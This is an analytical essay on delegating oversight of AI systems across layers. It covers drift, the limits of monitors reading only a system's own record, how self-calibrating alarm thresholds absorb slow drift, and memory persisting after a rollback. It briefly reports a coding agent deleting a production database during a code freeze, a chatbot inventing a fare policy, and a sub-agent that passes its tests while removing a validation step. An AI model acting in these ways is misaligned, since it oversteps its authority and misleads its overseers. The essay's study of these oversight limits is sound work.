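# Can governance authority over AI systems be safely delegated to layers that see only their own reference frame?

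## What is delegated, to whom, and what a reference frame is

A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares the temperature at its sensor with the setting and switches the heating on or off until the two agree. It can do this without supervision, but it cannot detect whether 20 degrees suits the people in the room or whether its sensor is accurate. If the sensor reads two degrees low, the thermostat heats the room to 22 degrees while the display shows 20.

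Governing AI systems raises the same problem, with more layers. Public authorities oversee the companies that develop AI models, the companies oversee their models, and the models increasingly direct and check other models. Each layer that receives authority can judge only by the measurements it takes and the standard it holds. The dispute over whether such delegation is safe, and for which kinds of authority, has roots in mid-twentieth-century cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations.

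A *layer* is a person, institution or AI system that directs or checks another, and that another may direct or check. Its *reference* is the standard or information against which it compares behaviour. Its *reference frame* is everything it can use to judge: its records, its measurements and the standard it holds. The thermostat's frame consists of two numbers, the setting and the sensor reading. *Drift* occurs when the goal a system actually pursues departs from the goal that someone authorised it to pursue. The householder authorised 20 degrees, and after the slip the thermostat in effect pursues 22, although nobody touched the dial. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a departure of the goal in the system's own record, read in the system's actual environment, from the goal that the responsible person or institution laid down. This covers the thermostat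 because it includes the environment. The stored number is intact, and only its relation to the room has changed.

The "20" on the display is a small example of *self-certification*, a layer's own declaration that it still meets its standard. An *overseer*, any layer, human or AI, that checks another's work, could expose the error with a second thermometer. That thermometer supplies an *outside reference*, which is information or judgment from beyond the *internal record*, all the inputs, states, outputs and logs that a system can read about itself. Li and colleagues use the term *anchor* for the point where such information enters. The second thermometer helps because it does not share the first one's fault, even though it is no more sophisticated and has no authority over the first. A second display wired to the old sensor would not help, because it would have the same fault.

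### Single-loop and double-loop learning

In their 1978 book *Organizational Learning*, the Harvard organisational theorist Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two ways in which organisations correct errors. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error and keeps its present policies and objectives. In double-loop learning, the correction changes the policies, objectives or underlying norms (quoted at length in *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education site infed). Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, illustrated the distinction with a thermostat set to hold a room at 68°F (20°C). The thermostat is doing single-loop learning as long as it follows that setting, and would be doing double-loop learning if it questioned the setting.

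The thermostat's two failures illustrate this distinction. Recalibrating the sensor requires an outside reference but leaves the goal unchanged, so anyone with a good thermometer can do it. Changing the setting may require no new measurement, but it does require the authority to decide how warm the room should be. Showing that a system needs outside information to find its own errors therefore doesn't establish who may change its goals, though much of the literature on AI oversight conflates the two.

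Argyris thought that most organisations are built for single-loop correction and suppress double-loop correction, often without knowing it. He described the top managers of a large newspaper, who treated their dealings with one another as win-lose contests. Most of them wanted a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system, and they got both. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones had moved inside the new system, where they were more difficult to see. He was just as doubtful about adding checkers, because quality-control units are themselves small organisations run on the same management theory as the units they inspect. He asked how a unit could monitor others while it had the same difficulties. Much the same question applies to an AI model that checks another from the same developer. However, the evidence for Argyris's broader theory is narrow, because he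 and his associates did most of the research on it themselves, according to the infed profile.

### The layers, with a coding agent at the bottom

Suppose a developer builds a coding agent and runs it on the company's own software. The agent is an AI system that reads code, edits files and runs tests, repeating these steps until the tests pass. It splits large jobs among sub-agents, each of which gets one piece. A separate monitoring model reads the logs and can block an action. A public authority imposes legal duties on the developer and can demand evidence that the developer meets them.

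| Layer | What it directs or checks | What it can judge by | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority | The developer | Law, the developer's filings, incident reports, inspections | Most of what happens inside any one run |
| Developer | The monitoring model and the agent | Company policy, test results, sampled logs, complaints | The runs that nobody sampled |
| Monitoring model | The agent and its sub-agents | The logs it receives and its written instructions | Proof that the logs are complete and the instructions current |
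| Coding agent | Its sub-agents | The task description, the code, test results, sub-agents' reports | The developer's reasons for wanting the task done |
| Sub-agent | Nothing below it | Its own piece of the task and the files it can open | The rest of the task |

Now suppose the developer asks for a faster service with no loss of accuracy. The agent passes one function to a sub-agent and tells it to cut the response time, but leaves out the condition about accuracy. The sub-agent deletes a validation step. Every test still passes because none covers that step. The sub-agent has followed its instruction, the agent's record shows a faster function and a clean test run, and the monitoring model finds no forbidden action in the log. Yet the service as a whole no longer matches what the developer authorised.

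The missing condition was in the agent's own task description, one layer above the mistake. The public authority had the widest remit but the least chance of noticing. The frames in this example overlap but do not nest neatly, which complicates the term *larger frame*. A larger frame contains information or standards that the lower layer lacks. But "larger" has several senses, and a frame can be larger in one sense and not in another.

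### Authority to act, to check and to set the standard

Governance authority over an AI system comes in three kinds, which people often conflate. Authority to act is the right to act, or permit others to, within given limits. Authority to check is the right to judge whether actions meet a standard. Authority to set the standard includes the right to revise it later.

The coding agent shows that action, checking and the standard can each be delegated separately. A company delegates only action when the agent writes the code and engineers review every change against requirements they wrote themselves. Li and colleagues cite Google's report that AI now generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. A company delegates only checking when engineers write the code and a model compares it with the company's written rules and can block a release, but can't edit the code or the rules.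 A team delegates only the standard when it lets a model set the acceptable response time and then does all the coding and testing itself. It can also do this unintentionally, by adopting the model's draft criteria without reading them closely.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, draw a related line in mathematical terms. They describe a system by four things that might change while it runs: the parameters of its controller, the choice among control strategies, the workflow that connects its components, and its objective. Agency, in their usage, is the set of these that the system itself determines during operation. Their five levels run as follows:

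- At level 1 all four are fixed, or switch only by a rule laid down in advance.
- At level 2 the system adapts its parameters and keeps a memory.
- At level 3 it chooses among predefined tools and strategies.
- At level 4 it rearranges its own workflow.
- At level 5 it can revise its objective.

Eslami and Yu distinguish autonomy from agency, since a system can run without outside intervention under a completely fixed policy. By their definitions, a thermostat is fully autonomous but has no agency. A coding agent that recruits and reorganises sub-agents would be at level 4, though its goal is still fixed from outside. The levels rank systems by what they may change and do not specify who checks the changes.

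Li and colleagues argue that a designer should first ask what reference a judgment needs and whether the system's internal record can supply it, then who checks and how often, and finally who may set or revise the goal. The answers can differ within a single job. For a coding agent, software can verify that the code compiles, sampled audits can cover its wider behaviour, and the people in charge choose between competing goals. Li and colleagues conclude that machines can take over execution, verification and routine decisions, provided that people or institutions keep authority over purposes.

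The three are harder to keep apart in practice because technical permissions do not follow the same lines. An agent that can edit the test files can change the standard by which others will judge its work, even if its assigned role does not include setting that standard. Li and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze. It evidently had the access to do this without the authority. They also recount the dispute over Air Canada's chatbot, which told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, although the airline had no such policy. The chatbot was meant only to apply the airline's standard, but it had in effect announced a new one. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible.

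Authority can also outlast its purpose. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes systems that keep running, with no attacker and no malfunction, after the reason for the original permission has changed or disappeared. One weakness it lists is checking a permission when it is issued but not when it is used. For example, a sub-agent might still hold credentials for a task that has been cancelled.

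### From cybernetics to AI

The idea that higher layers correct lower ones is older than any AI system of this kind. William Powers, who applied control engineering to living things from the 1950s on, proposed that behaviour comes from a hierarchy of control loops, in which each higher loop sets the reference for the loops below it. To raise an arm, a higher loop changes a lower loop's target joint angle rather than driving the muscles directly, and the lower loop then moves the joint to that angle. *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (Powers, 1993) contrasts organisms with household heating. The user of a heating system stands outside it and sets the dial, whereas in an organism the "user" is a higher system inside the same body.

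Powers also insisted that a control system controls its input, not its output. A thermostat controls the reading at its sensor, and the room's temperature follows only while the sensor works properly, so a slipped sensor causes no error that the thermostat can detect. Powers admitted that his theory was a minority position in the behavioural sciences, and it concerns organisms, so it is more useful as vocabulary for the claim about AI governance than as evidence for it.

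Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, applied similar thinking to organisations in his viable system model of the 1970s. Beer divided any organisation that can survive in a changing environment into five functions: the operations themselves, coordination among them, day-to-day control, a function that watches the outside world and the future, and a policy function that sets the organisation's purpose. An audit channel lets the control function inspect operations directly, without relying on their reports. The pattern repeats at every scale, so each operating unit contains all five functions and belongs to a larger organisation that also has them. Beer wanted operating units to keep as much freedom as the cohesion of the whole allowed. His model therefore supports delegation as much as it supports correction from above.

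Both strands reappear in recent writing on AI. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and model behaviour up to regulation. Perrier uses "layer" more broadly than this report does, to mean a point at which someone can measure or intervene. When people discover a misaligned objective high in the stack, the correction has to pass back down, for instance as a change to the training data. Perrier also asks for controllers at each layer that guarantee local performance and give the layer above a well-understood interface. Perrier argues for a research programme and illustrates it with a two-layer toy model.

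The bluntest version comes from Chris Ciappa's essay *You Cannot Correct Drift From Inside Your Own Drift*. Ciappa is a consultant who sells drift assessments, including a 30-minute "diagnostic" for $250, and the essay promotes his own architecture, the Drift Stack. His central example is a man driving an old pickup truck that pulls to the right. The driver holds the wheel a little to the left to compensate, then a little more, until the pressure feels normal. One day his hand slips and the truck lurches toward the ditch. Anyone outside the truck could have told him that its alignment was off. Ciappa extends the point to companies, governments and AI systems by analogy, without measurements.

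His argument is milder than his title. He argues that a drifting system cannot *reliably* use its own state as its *sole* reference, which leaves room for a system that detects some of its drift or also consults something else. He also accepts many outside references, including instruments, audits, cryptographic records and human oversight. Few of these need to rank above the system, just as the bystander who notices the truck has no authority over its driver. In a companion piece, *Inadmissibility vs. External Correction*, Ciappa distinguishes removing an action from a system's repertoire from checking over time whether the system should still be acting, and writes that a system "cannot be the final authority on whether it is still right". In a third essay, *Execution Authority as the Missing Control Surface in AI Governance*, he argues that risk begins with the permission to act, and so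 emphasizes the authority to act where the essay on drift emphasizes outside correction.

Engineers have long built hierarchies that deliberately give the upper layers less information. In the layered robot controllers described in the textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, the lower layers react fast and send up a simplified view that leaves out inessential details, which someone has to identify in advance.

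### Three positions

Some writers hold that a layer cannot detect drift in its own objectives, because it would have to measure the drift against the frame that has drifted. On this view, correction must come from a layer with a larger frame, and that layer must keep the authority to set and revise goals.

Advocates of bounded delegation answer that limits on a layer's actions, checks against outside references and the power to withdraw its authority can make the layer safe to rely on, even if it does not certify itself. They conclude that people can delegate action and much of the checking while keeping control of the goals.

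A third group holds that the upper layers are the ones that see too little, because they rely on the lower layers' summaries, and that the upper layers also drift. Moving authority upward can therefore take it away from the information that would have revealed the error.

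## The case that a layer cannot detect drift in its own objectives

A layer that checks its own goals has to compare them with a standard. If the standard has drifted along with the goals, the comparison shows no drift, as with the thermostat whose sensor had slipped.

Ciappa's essay illustrates this point but doesn't prove it. Three papers from 2026 are more precise about when it holds. Li and colleagues prove a limit on what any monitor can conclude from a system's own record. Atarmla's *The Price of Self-Calibration* proves limits on monitors that keep adjusting their own alarm threshold. Tallam's *Layered Mutability* describes agents that edit their own instructions and memory, and supports its argument with definitions and small experiments rather than a proof.

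### Two runs that leave the same record

Suppose a research paper cites an article, giving its authors, title, journal and year. Someone who has only the paper cannot tell whether the article exists, because the paper would read the same either way. Five more readers with the same pages could not tell either, but a search of the literature would settle the question in a minute. The example comes from Li and colleagues, who cite an audit finding that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 referred to a work that does not exist.

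Their Proposition 1 generalises the example, with a monitor in place of the reader and the system's internal record in place of the paper. It has two assumptions:

- Among the runs that the deployment permits, there are two that leave exactly the same record, although the system kept its authorised goal in one and drifted from it in the other.
- The monitor's verdict depends only on that record and on settings fixed beforehand.

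To certify the system, the monitor must return "no drift" in every permitted run without drift and in no permitted run with drift. The two runs, one with drift and one without, give the monitor the same input, so it returns the same verdict on both and is wrong about at least one. A committee of monitors fails for the same reason. Each member returns the same verdict on both runs, so any rule for combining their verdicts also gives the same output on both.

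The proof does not depend on how capable the monitor is. It covers any architecture, size or training method, and even monitors that no computer could run. This is the strongest feature of the case, because better models will not remove the limit, and only information that separates the two runs will.

The argument therefore depends entirely on the first assumption, which can fail. Li and colleagues say that someone has to establish it for each deployment, and that it does not follow just because the goal came from outside. They construct a case in which it holds. A coding agent has to update a particular service and can reach it only through an alias, a name that another system translates into an address. In one environment the alias leads to the right service, and in another to a different one. The agent's program, its inputs and every response it receives are the same in both, so when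 it updates the wrong service in the second environment, its logs contain no trace of the mistake. If the service supplies an authenticated identity, the records of the two runs differ and the proposition no longer applies.

This argument depends heavily on how drift is defined. Nothing inside the agent has changed, including the wording of its goal, but that wording now refers to something different. Many people would call that a mistake about the world rather than a change of objectives.

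The assumption is harder to satisfy when the stored goal itself changes, because an agent that still has its original instruction on record can compare it with the current one. That comparison is unreliable if the agent, or a fault, can overwrite the original, so whether an agent can detect this kind of drift depends largely on who can write to its logs. Suppose one agent was told from the start to cut a function's response time. Another was told to cut it without losing accuracy, but the second condition was later lost from both its task description and its history. The two agents' records now match, and only someone who kept a copy elsewhere can tell them apart.

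Li and colleagues also state that added information is enough exactly when it distinguishes every pair of permitted runs that share a record but need different verdicts. This condition does not depend on the rank of whoever supplies the information, so a developer or regulator who reads only the agent's logs is in the same position as the agent.

### Certifying all future behaviour

Li and colleagues show that a monitor has no general way to avoid this problem by examining a system's program before it runs and certifying that the system's goal will never change. They rely on the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in the 1930s: no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

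For any program, one can build a system that pursues its authorised goal while simulating the program one instruction at a time. If the program stops, the system switches permanently to a different goal; otherwise, it keeps its authorised goal forever. A procedure that could determine, for every such system, whether it keeps its goal would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

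This result is weaker in practice than it sounds. It applies to a procedure that must always give an answer, always be right, and cover an unlimited future for a class of systems that includes these contrived ones. A checker can instead simulate a fixed number of steps, answer "don't know" in hard cases, or accept only designs simple enough to analyse. The limit also applies to anyone who checks by computer. Li and colleagues note that moving the verifiers outside the system does not help, so a public authority would face the same obstacle as the agent, and the result gives no reason to think a lower layer is worse placed than a higher one. It is a good reason to keep checking while a system runs, and Li and colleagues calculate how far apart the checks can be.

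### A monitor that adjusts its own threshold

Proposition 1 shows that a certain kind of blindness is possible, but not how much drift could go undetected. Atarmla answers that question for one common type of monitor.

Many monitors work without ever learning which of their alarms were right. They receive a stream of scores, for instance a measure of how unusual each action of a coding agent looks, and raise an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Conditions change over time, and a fixed threshold might end up alarming constantly or never. A standard remedy is to let the threshold move so that the alarm rate stays near a target:

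$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here $q_t$ is the threshold at step $t$, and $e_t$ is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm at that step and 0 otherwise. The target alarm rate is $\alpha$, and the gain $\eta$ determines how far the threshold moves at each step.

With a target of 0.05 and a gain of 0.01, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095 and each quiet step lowers it by 0.0005. One alarm offsets nineteen quiet steps, so the threshold settles where one step in twenty sets off an alarm.

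Summing the rule over many steps cancels the intermediate thresholds, so the number of alarms beyond the expected 5% equals the threshold's total movement divided by the gain. Everything else in this part of the paper follows from that identity.

Suppose a fault suddenly raises every score by 1 unit. The threshold must eventually rise by 1 unit to restore the 5% alarm rate, so the fault causes 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 extra alarms in total. If the scores otherwise vary as random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the alarm rate first jumps to about 26% and then falls back to 5%. After that, the monitor's alarms are unrelated to the fault, which can continue for years without causing any more extra alarms.

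Now suppose the fault grows by 0.0001 per step. For the threshold to keep pace, the alarm rate must rise by 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01, to 6%. It stays at 6% however far the scores have moved.

| Fault | Shift after 10,000 steps | Extra alarms by then | Alarm rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Sudden shift of 1 unit | 1 unit | About 100 | 5% |
| Drift of 0.0001 per step | 1 unit | About 100 | 6% |
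| Drift of 0.001 per step | 10 units | About 1,000 | 15% |

The alarm rate thus depends on the drift's speed, not its size. Only a drift of 0.0095 or more per step exceeds the threshold, and the alarm rate then rises to 100%.

Atarmla checked the formulas by simulation, with a target of 0.1 and a gain of 0.05. Sudden shifts of 0.5 to 3 units produced exactly the predicted 10 to 60 extra alarms in all 50 repetitions. In another run, a slow drift that reached 8 units never pushed the alarm rate above 14%, whereas a sudden shift half that size briefly raised it to 26%. The simulations use artificial scores, so they confirm the algebra but show little about monitors in use. The exact results also assume a single stream of scores with independent noise.

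A reviewer who checked only whether the alarm rate was near its target would miss the slow drift, but one who watched for longer could find it. The threshold keeps pulling the alarm rate back towards the target, so over long periods the rate varies less than coin-tossing statistics predict. By Atarmla's formula, a reviewer who waits for an excess of three standard deviations would detect the 6% rate after roughly 2,000 steps, when the scores had moved by 0.2 units. With the coin-tossing formula, detection would take about 4,300 steps. At half the drift speed, the figures become about 4,000 and 17,000 steps.

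An even simpler check is to compare the threshold's present value with an old one, which shows that it has risen. Self-adjustment alone therefore does not hide the drift as long as somebody keeps the old value, but it is difficult to know why the threshold rose.

### Faults that look like permitted change

An agent's actions might look more unusual because the developer has switched to a new programming language, or because the agent's goal has drifted. Monitors adjust themselves because some changes are legitimate. Atarmla shows that if a monitor must tolerate legitimate changes, some faults cannot be detected by any method.

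Suppose a monitor must tolerate benign drift of up to 0.0001 per step in either direction, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm whatever path the drift takes within that limit. Now let a fault push the scores up by 0.0002 per step while benign drift pushes them down by 0.0001. The scores rise by 0.0001 per step, exactly as they would under benign upward drift with no fault. Because the scores are the same in both cases, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of detecting the fault. Neither more data nor a better detector removes this limit, and the fault can grow indefinitely.

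In general, a fault is undetectable if it equals the difference between two drifts that the monitor has to tolerate. If the tolerated drifts have a maximum speed $v$, the undetectable faults are those with speeds up to $2v$. A fault slower than $v$ is hidden even when nothing else is moving, because it looks the same as a permitted drift. A fault between $v$ and $2v$ is hidden only while benign drift offsets it. Atarmla calls this a worst-case result and says that detection may recover on average if such offsetting drift is known to be rare. An engineer watching one system can reasonably rely on that average, but it can't support a guarantee of performance under every permitted condition.

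Like the bibliography argument, the proof uses two situations that have the same data but different correct answers. It covers every detector that receives those scores under that obligation, including one in the layer above. A higher layer can do better only if it has more information, such as the date the developer changed languages.

The gain also affects what people come to regard as normal. Suppose reviewers ignore any deviation of less than one percentage point in the alarm rate. With a gain of 0.01, the monitor then absorbs every drift slower than 0.0001 per step without anyone flagging it. If the company then declares whatever the monitor absorbs to be normal, and requires all later checks to respect that, faults of up to 0.0002 per step become undetectable for everyone who complies. A tuning parameter sets this limit, without anyone having decided that such faults are acceptable.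 A lower gain narrows the range of hidden faults, but the monitor then takes longer to recover from legitimate changes.

One alternative is to keep the reference fixed. Conformal test martingales, a family of statistical methods for detecting change, rank each new observation against earlier ones and accumulate evidence when the ranks look odd. In the usual version, every new observation joins the comparison pool. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) both describe the weakness of this approach: observations from after a change fill the pool and make later ones look typical. Both papers use methods that compare each new observation with a fixed sample from before monitoring began. Atarmla objects that a fixed sample treats every change as a fault, which is no use where some changes are legitimate.

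*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that automated laboratories measure stable reference materials between samples and decide in advance how large a discrepancy will stop the work. The laboratory then sets aside everything since the last good check, recalibrates, and remeasures the references before resuming. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes something similar for autonomous robots. A robot's certified behaviour would serve as a lasting reference, and the robot would need recertification if its surroundings changed too much. The reference would then change only by explicit decision rather than silently, but somebody would still have to judge whether the new conditions are acceptable.

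### Agents that change themselves

An AI agent with a long-term memory can change the conditions it will later act under. Tallam lists five parts of such an agent that can change: its original training, its later training in acceptable behaviour, a written self-description, its memory, and any further changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Tallam calls these parts layers, though they all belong to one system.

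True drift, in this scheme, is a weighted sum of the changes in all five parts. Observable drift is the change in what overseers can inspect. Governance fails when true drift grows much faster than observable drift, and Tallam expects this to happen because the parts that most affect the agent's behaviour are the hardest to inspect. A reviewer can compare two versions of a self-description line by line and restore the old one. The reviewer can also read a memory, but cannot easily tell how strongly it will affect later decisions. Changes to the weights show up mainly in behaviour. Tallam describes a gradual failure in which each update is reasonable on its own, but together the updates produce a pattern of behaviour that nobody authorised.

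This is plausible, but the definitions do not require the gap between true and observable drift to widen. Tallam describes the numerical ratings for each part as illustrative.

The main evidence is an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The model began with a self-description that called for care and openness about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up a memory from users who praised speed. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory in place. A second model, GPT-4.1, read the answers to five difficult workplace problems and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each showed the decisive style. The average was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 for the edited agent with its memory, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that survived was therefore:

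$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

A reviewer who checked only the self-description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

However, the users had asked the agent to remember that the team valued speed above completeness, so an agent that kept giving quick answers was arguably doing what they had asked. The experiment is clearer evidence of an incomplete rollback than of a drifting goal. The cause was also visible to anyone who opened the memory.

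Tallam then ran a pilot on two other small models and ten new tasks, measuring how far the meaning of the answers had moved instead of asking a model to rate them. By that measure, 78% of the change survived in one model and 80% in the other. But the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks, so the restored agent carried nothing that the edited agent had produced. Any extra text in a model's context can alter its answers, and Tallam accepts that the pilot cannot separate that effect from a lasting influence of memory. A planned larger study will include an agent whose memory has been wiped.

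Tallam's argument also differs from the other two in being about overseers. Observable drift is the drift they can see, so a gap between it and true drift shows how they could be misled. Only experiments on models' self-knowledge can settle the separate question of whether the agent could notice its own drift.

### Detection without certification

Proposition 1 rules out a monitor that is right about every permitted run. Few instruments meet that standard, and people rely on them once they know how often they err. Li and colleagues accept this. A monitor that reads only the internal record can still recognise unusual behaviour, and tests can measure how well it does so under stated conditions. It will give the same answer for any two runs that share a record, but such pairs may be rare.

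*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a guarantee that falls short of certification but is still useful. The method starts with a mathematical model that predicts, at each step, how likely each possible next state of a system is. A monitor observes which state occurs, scores the prediction, and estimates the model's average accuracy as a range. With a probability chosen in advance, say 95%, the range contains the true value at every step of the run. "Alignment" here means that the model predicts the system well, not that the system's goals are right. The guarantee covers only the run so far, not the next step, and a drop in accuracy could come from a changed environment as easily as from a changed goal. The monitor is fast, taking about 260 microseconds per update with a million possible states.

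Li and colleagues list proof checking, compiling code and reconciling payments as tasks where the record completely determines the verdict. A program can check every output against a specification, so the first assumption of Proposition 1 fails and nobody needs to bring in outside information while the system runs. People must judge earlier whether the specification captures what they want. For example, the sub-agent that deleted a validation step passed every test because the tests left out the condition that mattered.

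A large middle ground lies between these tasks and the hopeless cases, and there is some experimental evidence about it. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained four kinds of simulated robot to walk or run and gave each a model that predicted its next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong began to distort the readings and recorded whether the prediction errors revealed the distortion. When the distortion grew steadily, the errors almost never revealed slow drift but almost always revealed fast drift, with only a narrow range of speeds between the two. Larger prediction models did not shift that range.

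A one-legged hopping robot often fell over before any detector reacted. At one level of drift, it fell after 25 steps on average and no detector reacted. However, this robot was so unstable that it fell in about half of its runs even with almost no drift.

Hong also reports that no detector detected a distortion that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and calls this a fundamental limit. But the comparison with steady distortion is uneven, because at the same nominal intensity the steady distortion had grown to 700 times the maximum size of the cyclical one by the end of a run. Atarmla cites Hong's results as an example of a self-adjusting monitor absorbing drift, but Hong's detectors used a fixed baseline from before the drift began. The experiments also concern faulty sensors, which leave a robot's goal unchanged, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to changes in goals.

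Where internal checks fail, the missing reference can be small. Companies often use one AI model to score the output of another, and investigate when the average score falls. The fall may mean that the product has become worse, or that the supplier of the judging model has changed it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026, a different Li from the one behind Proposition 1) tells these apart by having the current judge regularly rescore a small set of examples that people have already scored. The examples and the human scores never change, so if the gap between judge and humans shifts, the judge must have changed.

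In tests with a real change of model version, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. When the judge was given stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. The usual industry practice of repeating an ordinary significance test as each result arrives raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

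The set of examples has no authority over the judge and contains far less information than the judge can draw on. It works because the change in the judge could not affect it. Its weakness is the opposite of the self-adjusting monitor's. If the people who scored the examples would now score them differently, the method will not detect this and will keep holding the judge to their old standard.

### The closed cabin

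The term "reference frame" comes from physics. A passenger in a windowless cabin on a smoothly moving ship cannot tell from any experiment done there whether the ship is moving. By analogy, the argument goes, a layer cannot tell from inside its own frame that its goals have drifted.

The physics supports the argument less than it appears to. People in a closed cabin cannot detect steady motion in a straight line, but they can see a hanging lamp swing when the ship turns or brakes. Submarines navigate underwater on this principle. They start from a known position, measure every acceleration and rotation with onboard instruments, and calculate their current position. Small errors build up, so the crew must occasionally check the position against something outside. This is a better model of goal drift than the sealed cabin, because evidence from inside is informative but becomes less reliable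 over time, and an occasional outside reading restores its reliability.

The alarm rate of Atarmla's monitor shows how fast the scores are drifting but not how far they have drifted, much as instruments in the cabin measure acceleration but not speed. In both cases, a change goes undetected if it leaves every internal reading the same. Which changes do this depends on the system, and someone has to work it out for each one. This is the first assumption of Proposition 1 again, and the analogy cannot establish it.

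The analogy also fails because there is a fact about whether a system still pursues the goal that somebody authorised. In physics there is no absolute fact about whether the ship or the quay is in steady motion, so the passenger is not missing anything. A person on the quay can see at once that the ship is moving relative to the land, but their frame is only different from the passenger's, not larger. The analogy therefore shows why a layer may need a second point of reference, but not why that point must be higher up.

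## The case that correction must come from a layer with a larger frame

Proposition 1 shows why a layer may need information from outside its own record, but that information need not come from a higher layer. The argument therefore needs a second step to show that correction must come from a layer with a larger frame, and that this layer must keep authority over the goals.

Defenders of this claim draw on institutional design, mathematical logic, the meaning of control and the imperfections of AI training. These arguments support different conclusions, and only some of them put one layer above another.

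### Separating the judge from the judged

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that governing is a relation between two parties, so a party cannot govern itself. If a soccer team officiates its own match, the match has no referee. Sawaf thinks AI companies are in the same position when they set the danger thresholds for their models, run the tests and decide whether the results allow a release.

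Sawaf then imagines an AI system that checks its outputs against its own written principles and catches every violation. Sawaf says this would still not be governance, because the checker is part of the system it checks and can go wrong along with it. On this account, self-evaluation is reliable only if the evaluator is independent of what it evaluates or if the two fail independently.

This argument is about correlated errors, and correlation is a matter of degree. A separate monitoring model from the same developer shares some of the first model's faults, and a model from another company probably shares fewer. Sawaf nevertheless treats separation as either present or absent.

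The argument also better supports making a checker independent of the party it checks than ranking it above that party. Sawaf cites James Madison's defence of the separation of powers in *Federalist 51*, but Madison's branches of government check one another, and none outranks the others. An auditor can refuse to approve a company's accounts but cannot tell the company what to sell. A drug regulator does outrank the manufacturer, but like the auditor and the branches of government, it doesn't answer to the party it checks.

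Sawaf proposes a judgment layer between an AI system and its users. It would see every request before the system received it and every output before it took effect. Someone other than the system's operator would build and run the layer. It would answer to a different body, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. It would have to work at machine speed, because auditors and courts usually act after the event.

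The layer would outrank the developer because public authorities would write its rules, and separation alone would not be enough. Sawaf has not tested the design. A layer that judges outputs this quickly would probably be an AI system itself, with its own frame and ways of drifting.

### Who can reset the goal

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give four conditions for having it:

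- The person or group in control can set goals, and can reset them when circumstances change.
- It has a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- It has enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbs its plans, a requirement that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety.
- The goals of its subordinate parts fit its own goals and one another.

A delivery company, for example, sets routes and offers bonuses, while its drivers set smaller goals about how to drive and which parcels to unload. The company stays in control as long as the drivers' goals serve its own and it can still change the routes. A company that can no longer change what its AI agents pursue has therefore lost control, even if the agents carry out the old goal perfectly. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it.

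This is a reason to keep goal-setting away from lower layers whether or not they can detect their own drift. However, Chin and colleagues' definition is neutral about who ought to be in control. It applies to any actor that can set goals, including an AI system whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. If an agent resets its own goals and achieves them, the agent is in control and the company is not.

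The upper layer must meet the other conditions too. A board that keeps the right to change an agent's goal but receives no usable information about the agent has no working loop. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Their example is a heating system powerful enough for its building but configured never to run at full power. Similarly, an overseer with a stop button can halt an agent, but won't if nobody is willing to press it.

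Li and colleagues, citing Chin and colleagues, supply the missing claim about who ought to decide. They argue that anyone can provide information that clarifies what the people in charge already want, but revising the goal requires standing, by which they mean authority that institutions confer under rules they have adopted.

Suppose a coding agent discovers that an accuracy check takes half of a service's response time. It can report this, and it may be right that customers would prefer a faster service. The developer might reply that speed always mattered more, which clarifies the goal, or that speed will matter more from now on, which revises it. The agent may do the same thing next in either case, but it could not have made that revision itself, however good its information.

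An agent that could detect every change in its own goals would still lack the standing to choose new ones. The argument from standing therefore supports having an upper layer set the goals even if the argument about undetectable drift fails.

### Training that may leave mistaken values

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have and which it also uses to train them. *Claude's Constitution* says that AI training is still far from perfect, so a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct such problems before they spread. It says Claude should not undermine this oversight even where doing so seems to fit its other values, and "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning".

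Much of the argument depends on the clause about confidence. A model that detected flaws in its values could report them, but one that missed them would evaluate any proposed correction by those same values, and might be confident that it needed none.

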